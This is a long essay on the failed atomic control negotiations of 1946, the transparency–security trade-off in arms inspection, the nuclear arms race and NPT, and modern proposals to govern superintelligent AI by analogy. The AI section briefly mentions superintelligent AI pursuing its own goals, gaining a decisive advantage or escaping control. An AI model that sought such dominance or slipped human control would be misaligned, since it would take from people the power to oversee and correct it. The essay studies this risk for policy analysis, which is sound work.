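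Truman chose to talk to Britain and Canada first. When Byrnes raised the subject in Moscow in December, he proposed a United Nations commission, much the kind of general scheme that Stimson had advised against.

Bohr's approach was better timed. In August 1944 the United States had no bomb to threaten anyone with, the Soviet project was still small, and the two countries were fighting the same enemy. Telling Stalin about the American project would have given away little, since Soviet spies had already reported its existence. He knew his allies were hiding it from him, and their silence made him trust them somewhat less.

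Stimson's offer would have come after Stalin had ordered the crash program, but it would have been a good test of his intentions because it required so little. Stalin may have rejected Baruch's plan because of foreign ownership, inspection or the loss of the veto. He could not have cited any of these as a reason to refuse a simple halt by all three governments. His acceptance would have been harder to interpret, because nobody could have checked whether the secret Soviet program had stopped. Forrestal had this problem in mind when he objected to trusting a piece of paper. A direct approach might have made the two governments more willing to bargain, but they would still have had to agree on the transition and the inspections.

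### Who had to show their cards first

The problem of stages would have troubled even governments that wanted to agree. Baruch's plan began with a survey of uranium and thorium. Wallace told Truman in his letter of July 1946 that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play: American ignorance of Soviet atomic research and of Soviet ore. The United States had bombs, working plants, long-range bombers and bases around half the globe. Yet it was asking the Soviet Union "to reveal her only two cards immediately", after which the Americans would decide whether to go on with the game.

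If the United States walked out after the uranium survey, it would still have its bombs and would know where the Soviet uranium was. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. The Soviet Union could walk out too, but the Americans would keep what they had learned.

Wallace wanted the United States to commit to giving up its bombs by a fixed date, or in return for specific steps by other countries. Baruch's delegation replied that the treaty would set the stages in advance, so no government could decide them at will. This answered Wallace in principle, but a schedule in a treaty would not have forced the United States to carry out the last stage, and the Soviet Union would have had no bombs of its own to respond with.

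Gromyko proposed the reverse order, which would have shifted the risk to the Americans. If the agreement had failed, however, they could have built new bombs, while the Soviets could not have made a location secret again once an enemy knew it. This difference favors starting by giving up a few bombs rather than with the survey, but American officials were unlikely to accept that order either.

Small, alternating steps are the usual remedy, because each side risks less at a time. In November 1945 Bush had proposed a sequence that ran from basic science through inspection to the conversion of American bombs to peaceful uses. The State Department's December version allowed a later stage to begin before an earlier one was complete, which might have let the two sides move in parallel. But it would have been hard to find steps of equal value, because there was no common measure for comparing a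 bomb, a mine and a blueprint, and the two governments disagreed about what each was worth.

### The transparency–security trade-off

Inspection created another problem that would have lasted beyond the transition. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) asked why states pay for arms races when an agreement to limit arms would save them all money. The usual answer is that states fear cheating, but Coe and Vaynman argue that a state can prove it is not cheating by allowing inspection. They think states refuse because inspectors looking for forbidden weapons also learn other things that would help in a war. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

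The model has a monitoring state and a state that might arm. In each period, the monitoring state either offers a way to divide whatever the two are disputing or takes costly action, such as going to war or arming itself. The other state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to work secretly on a new weapon. Monitoring may miss this work, but it never produces a false alarm. If the monitoring state detects cheating, the deal ends.

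A deal has to make cheating unattractive. In slightly simplified notation, the state that might arm will comply if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

The right side is the temptation to cheat. *G* is how much better off the state would be with the weapon than after getting caught, λ is the chance that one period of work produces the weapon, and *k* is the cost of the work. The left side is what the state risks losing. *S* is what a deal saves both states by avoiding an arms race or war, and the bracketed term is the chance that the cheating comes to light. That happens if the work succeeds and the state reveals its weapon, or if the work has not yet succeeded and monitoring detects it, which it does with probability τ. The factor δ is slightly below 1 because the future counts for a little less than the present.

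The inequality sets a minimum for τ, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. The minimum is higher for a weapon that a state can build quickly or that would greatly shift the balance of power. It is also higher for a total ban than for a limit such as a hundred bombs each, because a few hidden bombs matter much more when nobody else has any. Both 1946 plans would have banned the bomb entirely, so they needed the strictest monitoring.

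The security requirement limits how much inspection can reveal. If inspectors learn too much, the monitoring state will do better by attacking, or by arming against the weaknesses they have found, than by keeping the deal. The other state foresees this and refuses to admit inspectors. A deal is possible only if the minimum inspection needed to verify compliance stays within this limit.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspection revealed only whether a state was cheating, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the monitoring state would learn of cheating at once and could respond exactly as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by trying one. Coe and Vaynman therefore argue that hostile intentions and fear of cheating are not enough to prevent arms control unless inspection is also dangerous.

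### An example with invented numbers

Suppose 100 sites in the Soviet Union could hide a forbidden plant, one of them does, and inspectors choose sites at random. Washington wants a 70 percent chance of finding the plant, so it needs inspectors to visit 70 sites. Moscow thinks that if foreigners see more than 40 sites, they will be able to tell American bombers where its important plants are.

No number of inspection visits satisfies both governments. Forty visits leave Washington with a 60 percent chance of missing the hidden plant, and 70 leave Moscow exposed. Fifty-five are too few for Washington and too many for Moscow. Neither government's limit would change even if the Soviet Union had no hidden plant and the United States had no wish to attack.

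Spreading the visits over several years does not solve the problem. If inspectors chose 40 sites afresh each year, they would have a 78 percent chance of finding the plant within three years, but by then they would also have seen about 78 of the sites. The delay would help Moscow only if the information went out of date.

Other changes could open a range that both governments would accept:

| Change | Visits Washington needs | Visits Moscow allows | Acceptable range |
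| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70 | 40 | None |
| American intelligence rules out half the sites | 35 | 40 | 35 to 40 |
| A secret program needs three plants at separate sites, and finding any one exposes it | 33 | 40 | 33 to 40 |
| Moscow trusts the inspectors to report only violations | 70 | 80 | 70 to 80 |

None of these changes was easy to make in 1946. The United States had no agents in the Soviet Union and no satellites, so it could rule out very little. A government can also put several plants in one place, which weakened the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants' argument that a secret program would need many conspicuous plants. The Soviet Union built its first production reactor, its plutonium extraction plant and the plant that shaped the metal at a single complex in the Urals.

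The consultants' best hope was that both sides would trust the Atomic Development Authority's international staff as inspectors. Coe and Vaynman agree that a third party could in principle remove the trade-off, but only if both sides trust it to keep secrets and report violations. Moscow did not trust the proposed control body, because Skobeltsyn expected it to be American in practice.

### The evidence for the trade-off

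Coe and Vaynman tested their theory on three sets of negotiations. United Nations inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had concealed his weapons programs. That office also protected Saddam, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American intelligence had also reportedly penetrated the inspection teams. Saddam obstructed the inspectors mostly at these sensitive sites. Senior American officials concluded that he was hiding weapons, but he had none, and the United States invaded in 2003.

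Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships but not their armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so spies and newspapers could count them. Limits on land and air forces would have needed inspectors, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how little it had in stock. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried that France might stop relying on British protection if it saw the "bareness of the cupboard".

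The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on missile limits in the 1970s, after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos, though not mobile missiles. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of mobile missiles "anytime, anywhere", then realized that it could not accept them on its own territory. The 1987 treaty eliminated a whole class of land-based missiles and provided for narrower inspections. At one Soviet factory, a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

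The theory fits these cases well. The warships are especially good evidence because the same governments, negotiating in the same years, managed to agree only on what they could see. But Coe and Vaynman did not use 1946 as a case study. Their earliest document from the superpowers' rivalry is a 1951 CIA estimate, in which the agency observed that more thorough inspection would make it harder for the Soviets to hide things and easier for them to learn American secrets.

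Coe and Vaynman's clearest evidence on Soviet fears comes from the American side and dates from after the monopoly ended. A 1963 paper for the US arms control agency judged that Moscow's main worry about inspection was that it would give the Americans more targets. Soviet conduct supports this judgment. In 1959 the Soviet Union accepted inspections in Antarctica, where it had no military secrets, so Coe and Vaynman infer that it did not object to inspection on principle.

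### Objections to the model

In the model, punishment follows automatically once monitoring detects a violation. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute skeptical of arms control, argues that Washington has often been reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the agreement. It also doubts that opponents with hostile aims will limit weapons they consider vital to their goals. If a government expects no punishment, even perfect inspection will not deter it. The objection is serious for 1946, when Baruch and his critics disagreed about whether anyone would punish a great power. It does not refute the trade-off, but it means removing the trade-off might not be enough.

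Another difficulty is that the maximum and minimum depend on what leaders believe. Before the 1987 treaty, Soviet leaders decided that their officers were resisting inspection mostly to hide waste and incompetence, and that letting inspectors in would embarrass the officers but hardly change the balance of power. This change of mind made a deal possible. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that changes of leadership and other domestic upheavals can make arms control easier, which gives some support to Zubok's speculation about Stalin's death. It also makes intention harder to separate from structure, because a more trusting ruler in Moscow would have tolerated more inspection visits.

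The main version of the model also leaves out the problem of stages. Only one state might arm, and the other has nothing to give up, whereas in 1946 the monitoring state already had the weapon and was supposed to surrender it. Coe and Vaynman's appendix extends the model to two states that can both arm and inspect each other. In that version, no deal exists if the trade-off is too severe for either state, but there is still no transition in which one side disarms while the other opens up to inspection.

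### How far the trade-off explains 1946

The trade-off seems to have been severe for the Soviet Union. As the Harmon report showed, American planners did not know where the Soviet atomic plants were, so secrecy was one of the plants' best defenses. Inspectors free to search any suspicious site would have revealed those locations. The Soviets had reason to fear an attack on the plants, since Groves had considered destroying foreign plants and some Americans were openly calling for it. Wallace warned Truman at the time about the danger to Moscow. Inspectors might also have seen the ruined industry, prison labor and general poverty that Stalin's government worked hard to conceal.

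The United States also had something to hide. It had very few bombs, far fewer than most people assumed, and Zaidi and Dafoe list disclosure of the number among the risks of cooperation. Revealing it would have weakened whatever influence the bomb gave Truman in the meantime.

Atomic energy was in some ways a good candidate for control. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines how cooperation depends on a technology's civilian uses, which states do not want to give up. In 1946 no country had an atomic power industry, so limits would have reduced production very little. The plants were also large and few. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors can verify a ban on making fissile material less intrusively than a ban on turning it into bombs, which people could do quickly on almost any military base. The consultants had therefore concentrated on the right activity. Inspectors would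 still have had to search a very large and closed country for undeclared plants.

The trade-off does not explain everything Moscow rejected. The Soviet Union would have objected to foreign ownership of its atomic industry even if inspectors could have seen nothing but bombs. The inspections it offered in June 1947 were probably the most exposure Stalin was prepared to discuss, and they fell well short of what the UNAEC majority thought necessary.

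Because of this trade-off, Stalin's refusal of wide inspection is poor evidence that he would have refused every plan, though it is commonly used that way. A government afraid of American bombers would have kept inspectors away from its secret sites even if it did not plan to cheat. The crash program and Gromyko's recollection are better evidence, and they make it likely, though not certain, that Stalin would have refused them all.

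## What followed when the monopoly ended

From August 1949, two hostile powers had atomic bombs, with no international authority to control them. Baruch, Einstein and Russell had all warned that this would lead to an arms race and then an atomic war, but so far only the arms race has happened.

### What the three men predicted

| Forecaster | Date | Prediction | Outcome by 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
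| Einstein | November 1945 | War is sure to come while powerful nations remain sovereign, though nobody can tell when | The United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other |
| Baruch | June 1946 | The choice is "World Peace or World Destruction", and failure will make every man "the slave of Fear" | Decades of fear, but no destruction |
| Russell | 1950 | By 2000 human life will have ended, civilization will have collapsed, or one government will hold all the major weapons | None of the three |

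Only Russell set a deadline, in *Unpopular Essays*, and he allowed for "something quite unforeseeable". Einstein gave no date, so no number of peaceful years could prove him wrong. Williams, writing when the world had some 27,000 nuclear weapons, judged that Baruch's prophecy had proved "all too accurate". That judgment is fair for the half of the prophecy about fear. The half about war matters more to the argument for using the monopoly to gain security, because Russell had defended his threats against the Soviet Union by pointing to the war he expected later.

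### The arms race

| Date | Warheads worldwide | Nuclear-armed states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1949 | About 170, nearly all American | 2 |
| 1959 | About 13,400, of which 12,298 were American | 3 |
| 1986 (the peak) | About 70,300 | 7, counting Israel and South Africa |
| January 2026 | About 12,187 | 9 |

The American counts for 1949 and 1959 come from the Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993*. The Soviet share in 1959, roughly 1,000 warheads, is an outside estimate. The last two rows come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running estimate.

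The danger grew faster than the number of warheads. Between 1949 and 1959, the number of American warheads rose 72-fold. Mainly because of the hydrogen bomb, their combined explosive power rose more than 4,500-fold, from about 4 megatons to about 19,000 (a megaton equals a million tons of TNT).

The end of the monopoly was only one cause of this buildup. The American stockpile was already growing before any other country had a bomb, and a government that expects to lose its monopoly has a reason to build weapons while it still has one. During the 1950s, the United States also built far more weapons than the Soviet Union did.

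Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, estimate that the world had built more than 125,000 warheads since 1945, about 97 percent of them in the two superpowers. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 in 1967 and had fallen to 3,748 by September 2023, according to the Department of Energy (2024). Most of the decline in world totals took place in the 1990s, Kristensen and colleagues point out, though officials often credit recent treaties for it.

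The bomb also spread more slowly than people feared. In 1963 President Kennedy thought 15 to 25 countries might have it in the 1970s. Some governments gave it up. South Africa secretly built six weapons and dismantled them in 1990 and 1991, according to the Brookings Institution's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-1996* (1998). Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent the Soviet warheads on their soil back to Russia.

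### Deterrence as the explanation for the missing war

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that the bomb had kept the peace. He reasoned that leaders usually start wars because they think they can win with bearable losses, and that nuclear weapons make that mistake much harder. Even without knowing how many enemy warheads would survive his first strike, an attacker could lose his largest cities if a few did, and hardly any gain would justify that risk. Waltz concluded that a slow spread of the bomb to more countries would probably make the world safer.

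If Waltz is right, the forecasters of the 1940s went wrong because they assumed later arsenals would be like the early ones, with a few bombs on each side at bases an enemy could find. Whoever struck first might then have disarmed the other. By the late 1960s both superpowers had missiles in submarines and buried silos, so a surprise attack could no longer prevent retaliation.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is good evidence for Waltz, since both governments backed away from a war that either could have started. But the bomb has not stopped every attack on a country that had it. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, and India and Pakistan fought in the mountains of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. Defenders of deterrence can point out that these wars stayed limited.

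John Mueller, another political scientist, doubted in 1988 that the bomb had made much difference. He thought the memory of the Second World War would have been enough to keep the superpowers from fighting a third world war. His view cannot be tested directly, because there is no Cold War without nuclear weapons to compare with the real one.

### Two false alarms

Deterrence also created a new way for a war to start. Missiles could arrive within half an hour, so each side had to detect an attack and decide on a reply within minutes, and relied on computers to do so.

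On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defense command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. American bomber and missile forces went on full alert and an airborne command post took off, according to Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019). Software that simulated a Soviet attack had somehow fed its data into the live warning system. Burr records that the Soviet leadership heard about the incident and complained to Washington. On 21 November, Colonel William Odom, the military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, forwarded the defense secretary's explanation. In his covering memorandum, *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Odom recommended that Carter read the long version, "if only for the record".

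The best-known part of the story comes from Odom's superior, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012) relates that he told Robert Gates, later secretary of defense, that Odom woke him at three in the morning to report some 250 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter to recommend retaliation when Odom called again to say it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates this to 9 November, but the NORAD alarm that day came in mid-morning, Washington time, so Brzezinski may have been remembering a different alarm.

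The most likely candidate is the alarm of 3 June 1980, which did come at night. Screens showed 2 incoming missiles, then none, then 200, according to The Black Vault's *False Nuclear Attack Warning June 3 1980*. Minuteman missile crews apparently received launch warnings, and bomber crews began boarding their planes. The erratic numbers made the operators suspicious, and technicians later traced them to a faulty computer chip.

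Another false report in the same period was of a missile off the coast of Oregon. Odom told Brzezinski that it had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*.

It is hard to say how close either alarm came to causing a war. The warning computers failed badly, but the officers on duty checked other sensors, found no missiles and held back. Even if Brzezinski had reached Carter, Carter could have waited. But it was luck that neither alarm came during a crisis. An officer who saw 200 missiles on his screen during the Cuban crisis would have had much more reason to believe they were real.

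### What 77 years without atomic war can prove

Another reading is that the record is too short to settle much. If the chance of an atomic war is the same every year, *p*, then the chance of getting through *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. From August 1949 to August 2026 is 77 years, and 0.99⁷⁷ is about 0.46. So even if the risk had been 1 percent every year, the world would have had about a 46 percent chance of avoiding atomic war for the whole period.

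| Yearly chance of atomic war | Chance of none in 77 years | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 percent | 93 percent | 10 percent |
| 1 percent | 46 percent | 63 percent |
| 4.5 percent | 3 percent | 99 percent |

The last row is roughly the risk someone in 1950 had to assume to think war 90 percent likely by 2000. The record is strong evidence against that risk, and so against Russell's forecast, but it is much weaker evidence for choosing between the other two rows. Someone who thought those two equally likely in 1949 should now favor the lower risk by only two to one, even though the lower one implies a fairly safe century and the higher one a probable catastrophe.

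Assuming a constant risk is a simplification. One year with a 54 percent chance of war and 76 years with no risk would also give a 46 percent chance of avoiding war. The record is also slightly biased, because a war that killed everyone would have left nobody to observe it.

Waltz could fairly reply that the argument leaves out everything known about why leaders held back. A good theory of deterrence is a reason to favor the lower estimates. But the theory is about leaders choosing whether to attack, so it is less reassuring about faulty chips.

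### The agency of 1957 and the treaty of 1968

Governments eventually built a much weaker substitute for Baruch's plan. In December 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised not to use it for weapons. He also proposed an international agency, which opened in 1957 as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Unlike the Atomic Development Authority, the IAEA mostly inspects what states own. Summerscales thinks this was more realistic, since uranium was no longer scarce.

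The agency's inspections, known as safeguards, work much like an audit. A state declares how much uranium and plutonium it has at each plant. Inspectors then compare the declaration with their own measurements, and put seals and cameras on the material so that nobody can remove it unnoticed between visits. Some instruments let them measure what is in a container without opening it. All IAEA inspectors train on such instruments at Los Alamos.

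Sharing civilian technology also helped some countries toward the bomb. India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, used plutonium made in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It allowed the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) to keep their weapons, but required them to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith. All other members promised never to acquire the bomb and to accept IAEA safeguards, and in return got a right to peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

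| Part of the American plan of 1946 | What became of it |
| --- | --- |
| International inspection | It survived, and is compulsory for NPT members without the bomb |
| Control of uranium and plutonium | It survived as accounting; states own the material |
| International ownership of dangerous plants | Governments dropped it |
| A ban on national enrichment | Governments dropped it; NPT members may enrich uranium under inspection |
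| Punishment without a veto | Governments dropped it; the IAEA reports violations to the Security Council, where the veto applies |
| Elimination of existing bombs | It became a promise to negotiate, with no date |

The result resembles the Soviet proposal of June 1947 more than Baruch's plan, and it shares the weakness that the UNAEC majority saw in that proposal. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had run a large secret weapons program while passing its regular inspections. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a stronger agreement that gives inspectors access to more places, but each state decides whether to sign it.

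The long dispute over Iran's enrichment plants has been about the government's intentions, which the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had wanted to spare inspectors from judging.

Still, nine nuclear-armed states are far fewer than Kennedy feared. The treaty is part of the reason, but many countries also chose not to build the bomb because a nuclear-armed ally protected them or because they had no use for it.

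### Why vulnerability made agreement easier

Boudreaux and colleagues, as summarized by Hatz (2025) in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, contrast the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with the Baruch Plan. They argue that the treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both saw an advantage in keeping the bomb from everyone else.

The NPT required much less of Washington and Moscow than the plans of 1946 had, and placed the burden on countries without the bomb. Neither power had to give up any warheads, so there was no transition that would leave one side exposed and no quarrel over stages. They did not have to admit foreign inspectors to their weapons plants, so the transparency–security trade-off did not arise between them. The Soviet Union also feared a West German bomb, and the United States did not want one either.

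Vulnerability explains why a treaty was easier to reach in an equal standoff than under a monopoly. In 1946 the Soviet Union would have had to accept a lasting disadvantage in the skills and plants needed to make a bomb, but by 1968 neither superpower had a comparable advantage to protect. Vulnerability cannot be the whole explanation, because Soviet missiles could reach American cities several years before 1968. The Cuban missile crisis and China's first nuclear test in 1964 probably helped too.

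### Arms control in 2026

The superpowers first limited their own arsenals in 1972, and the last treaty to do so was New START, signed in 2010. It allowed each side 1,550 warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), on-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation. He said Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while NATO was seeking its defeat in Ukraine, an almost pure example of the trade-off between transparency and security. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without a binding limit for the first time in more than fifty years.

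Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year, but President Trump did not accept. His administration wants a treaty that includes China, which had about 620 warheads at the start of 2026, compared with 3,700 in the American military stockpile and 4,400 in the Russian one. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* reports that China refuses because its arsenal is so much smaller.

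Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November. They declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", repeating a statement Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had made in 1985. They also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) called the promise "useful but woefully insufficient", noting that the same three countries have held a formal dialogue with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results. The association wants all five countries to freeze the size of their nuclear forces while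 they negotiate.

The world's total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old ones. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that the number available for use rose by about 130 during 2025, to 9,745, and that between 2,100 and 2,200 are on high alert. They expect new warheads to outnumber dismantled ones soon. Outsiders will also find warhead numbers harder to check, because the official figures on deployed American and Russian weapons ended when New START expired.

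The NPT remains in force but is under strain. Its members meet every five years to review it, and in May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time running. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure mainly to the conflict over Iran, because members could not agree on a paragraph about Iran's violations. Russia, China and Iran then blocked even an agreement on how to improve the reviews. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called the third failure "disastrous for this regime". The United States and Russia can still destroy each other, as they could in 1968, but this mutual vulnerability has evidently not been enough to keep them negotiating.

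## Proposals for a monopoly on dangerous AI that repeat the choices of 1945–1949

In the past dozen years, people who worry about artificial intelligence have reopened the 1940s argument over who should hold a dangerous technology. Their main concern is superintelligence, AI that would far exceed people at nearly all intellectual work. Some fear that whoever builds it first could dominate everyone else, and others fear that nobody could control it. They have variously proposed a lead for one country, international ownership, a ban and the use of force, often citing the atomic case.

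### Bostrom's comparison

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made the comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought the first project to build superintelligence might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world. It might then form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

He took the United States of 1945 to 1949 as a rough precedent, since it might have created a singleton in either of two ways. It could have built up its arsenal and threatened to destroy any other country's atomic industry, an approach he associated with Russell and von Neumann. Or it could have used the bomb as a bargaining chip to get a strong international government, in the form of a United Nations that had no veto and held the only atomic weapons. He considered the Baruch Plan a version of this second approach.

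Bostrom asked whether the holder of such a lead would exploit it. People often hold back because they are unsure of winning, expect heavy losses, or have trouble coordinating their organizations. A superintelligent AI pursuing its own goals might have few of these reasons. Bostrom recommended that developers collaborate and build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity, not that one country seize the lead.

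The precedent is weaker evidence about restraint than it seems, because Truman never had an advantage as large as the one Bostrom imagined, as the Harmon report showed.

### Keeping an American lead

In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national lead in AI. He expected AI to match human researchers by about 2027 and then speed up its own development. He thought the resulting military advantage could overcome even a rival's nuclear deterrent, so the United States had to build such AI before China did. He argued that the government would have to take charge of the work, much as it had with the Manhattan Project, and that a lead of two years instead of two months would let the country slow down to make the technology safe.

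His plan for other countries drew on atomic history too. An inner group of democracies would develop superintelligence together, as Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Quebec to do with the bomb. Other countries, including some that were not democracies, would share the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own projects, as in Eisenhower's 1953 offer. The Quebec agreement is an awkward model, since Congress ended the cooperation with Britain three years later.

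The weakest premise in Aschenbrenner's case is that one holder can keep the technology from others. He complained that the AI companies guarded their secrets so badly that China could easily steal them, and he wanted to secure the laboratories at once and build the data centers in the United States or allied democracies. But Los Alamos had military guards and censors, and Fuchs still gave its bomb design to the Soviet Union. According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord studied that failure for lessons about AI and concluded that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas would leak and rival teams would stay close behind, leaving very little time for safety research. If Ord is right, Aschenbrenner's two-year lead would shrink when the country needed it.

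Aschenbrenner also argued that the American government could be trusted with so much power because it had courts, a constitution and a military chain of command, whereas a private company had only its chief executive. That is a good reason for an American to prefer the government, but these checks protect China no more than Truman's promise to consult Congress protected Stalin.

Even a large lead might be worth less than Aschenbrenner thought. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania with differing views on the dangers of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most tasks as well as people. In one of them, Fearon, whose work on the commitment problem helps explain preventive war, argues that AGI would not let a country safely destroy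 a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces. The attacker could not test such a complex operation in real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or cut its systems off from outside networks. If he is right, a country behind in AI would still have its nuclear deterrent.

### What American policy has adopted

The American government has made leading in AI its goal but has not taken over AI development. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The government has created no such program, and private companies still own the leading models.

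The institute that criticized Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control also describes how the Trump administration changed direction on AI (NIPP 2026). In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Three months later, the Commerce Department withdrew the previous administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited exports of advanced chips worldwide, two days before it was due to take effect.

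The administration has kept some controls and added others. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the most advanced Nvidia chip China may buy is the second-tier H200, and only under license. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for overseas data centers where Chinese users rent computing power. According to a June 2026 article in Persuasion, the administration also used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two models made by the American company Anthropic, which then disabled both. That ban is a small step toward the "restricted data" rules of 1946, though it applied to products a company had already made.

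Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defends the American lead as the best protection against dangerous Chinese models. He says China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to build its own chips, and that it is "probably many years behind". Groves said much the same about Soviet industry. Bessent may be right, but a rival that turns down American chips to make its own is working to end its dependence on the United States.

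Inside the United States, the administration relies largely on a voluntary accord that six companies signed in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor model safety. They also aim to have a committee of each company's board review compliance by the end of January. These checks are much weaker than those Aschenbrenner expected from a government project.

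### An international owner for dangerous AI

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager (2024) revived the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of international control and applied it to advanced AI. They admit that countries would give up a great deal of sovereignty and that there is no modern precedent. But according to Hatz, they argue that new technologies may require solutions on that scale. She also describes their less demanding alternative, "NPT+", in which a limited number of states would have advanced AI, follow agreed rules for using it and share its benefits with everyone else.

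In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis had proposed something closer to the Atomic Development Authority. Their Multinational AGI Consortium would be the only body allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and its members would enforce a moratorium on that work by everyone else. Like the consultants of 1946, the three would leave the less dangerous work to nations and companies.

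The weakest premise of these plans is that the world can safely reach the point where a single body holds dangerous AI. The United States would have to hand over its lead, China would have to open its computing centers to foreigners, and each would want the other to go first. A member that expected to be outvoted would also have the same reason to refuse that the Soviet Union had.

In 2025, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, suggested a more modest kind of owner. Their model is Intelsat, the organization that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own the world's communications satellites. Members voted in proportion to their investment, and the United States began with more than half the votes. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that this arrangement served the United States and its allies better than a purely American system would have.

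An American majority would make the plan easier for Washington to accept, but it would remove the promise that no single nation would be in charge, which made an international owner attractive in 1946. Intelsat illustrates the problem, since the Soviet Union stayed out and set up a rival network in 1971. A second satellite network posed little danger, but a second superintelligence project would create the race that an international owner is supposed to prevent.

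Vaynman and Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, propose an "AI cartel" instead of joint ownership of the technology. Its members, leading states and companies, would agree on ways to tell military AI from civilian AI, such as watermarks or distinct hardware. Vaynman and Volpe think inspectors could not police AI itself without seeing too many military and commercial secrets. They say companies would join because members could charge governments more, keep access to rich markets and get public help with the cost of complying. The cartel could make some weapons easier to count, but it would not stop a member from building superintelligence.

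Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) also relies on a club, whose members would regulate their most advanced AI, share the benefits and together keep chips from countries that stayed out. As Hatz notes, Emery-Xu and his co-authors recognize that such clubs can divide the world into countries with and without the technology, a complaint critics have long made about the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

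### Banning superintelligence first

Miotti, one of the consortium's proposers, has also drafted a ban. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would prohibit human-level AI and superintelligence. Because these are hard to define, it would also prohibit any system trained with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about twenty times that amount. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, so the treaty would have outlawed possession of a product already on sale. The limit would fall as better methods let people do more with less computing.

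Like Gromyko's proposal, the draft puts the ban before verification. Governments would accept the ban at once and report their own large stocks of chips, but they would only promise to negotiate about setting up an agency to verify compliance and letting independent evaluators into their countries. They would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia each have a veto.

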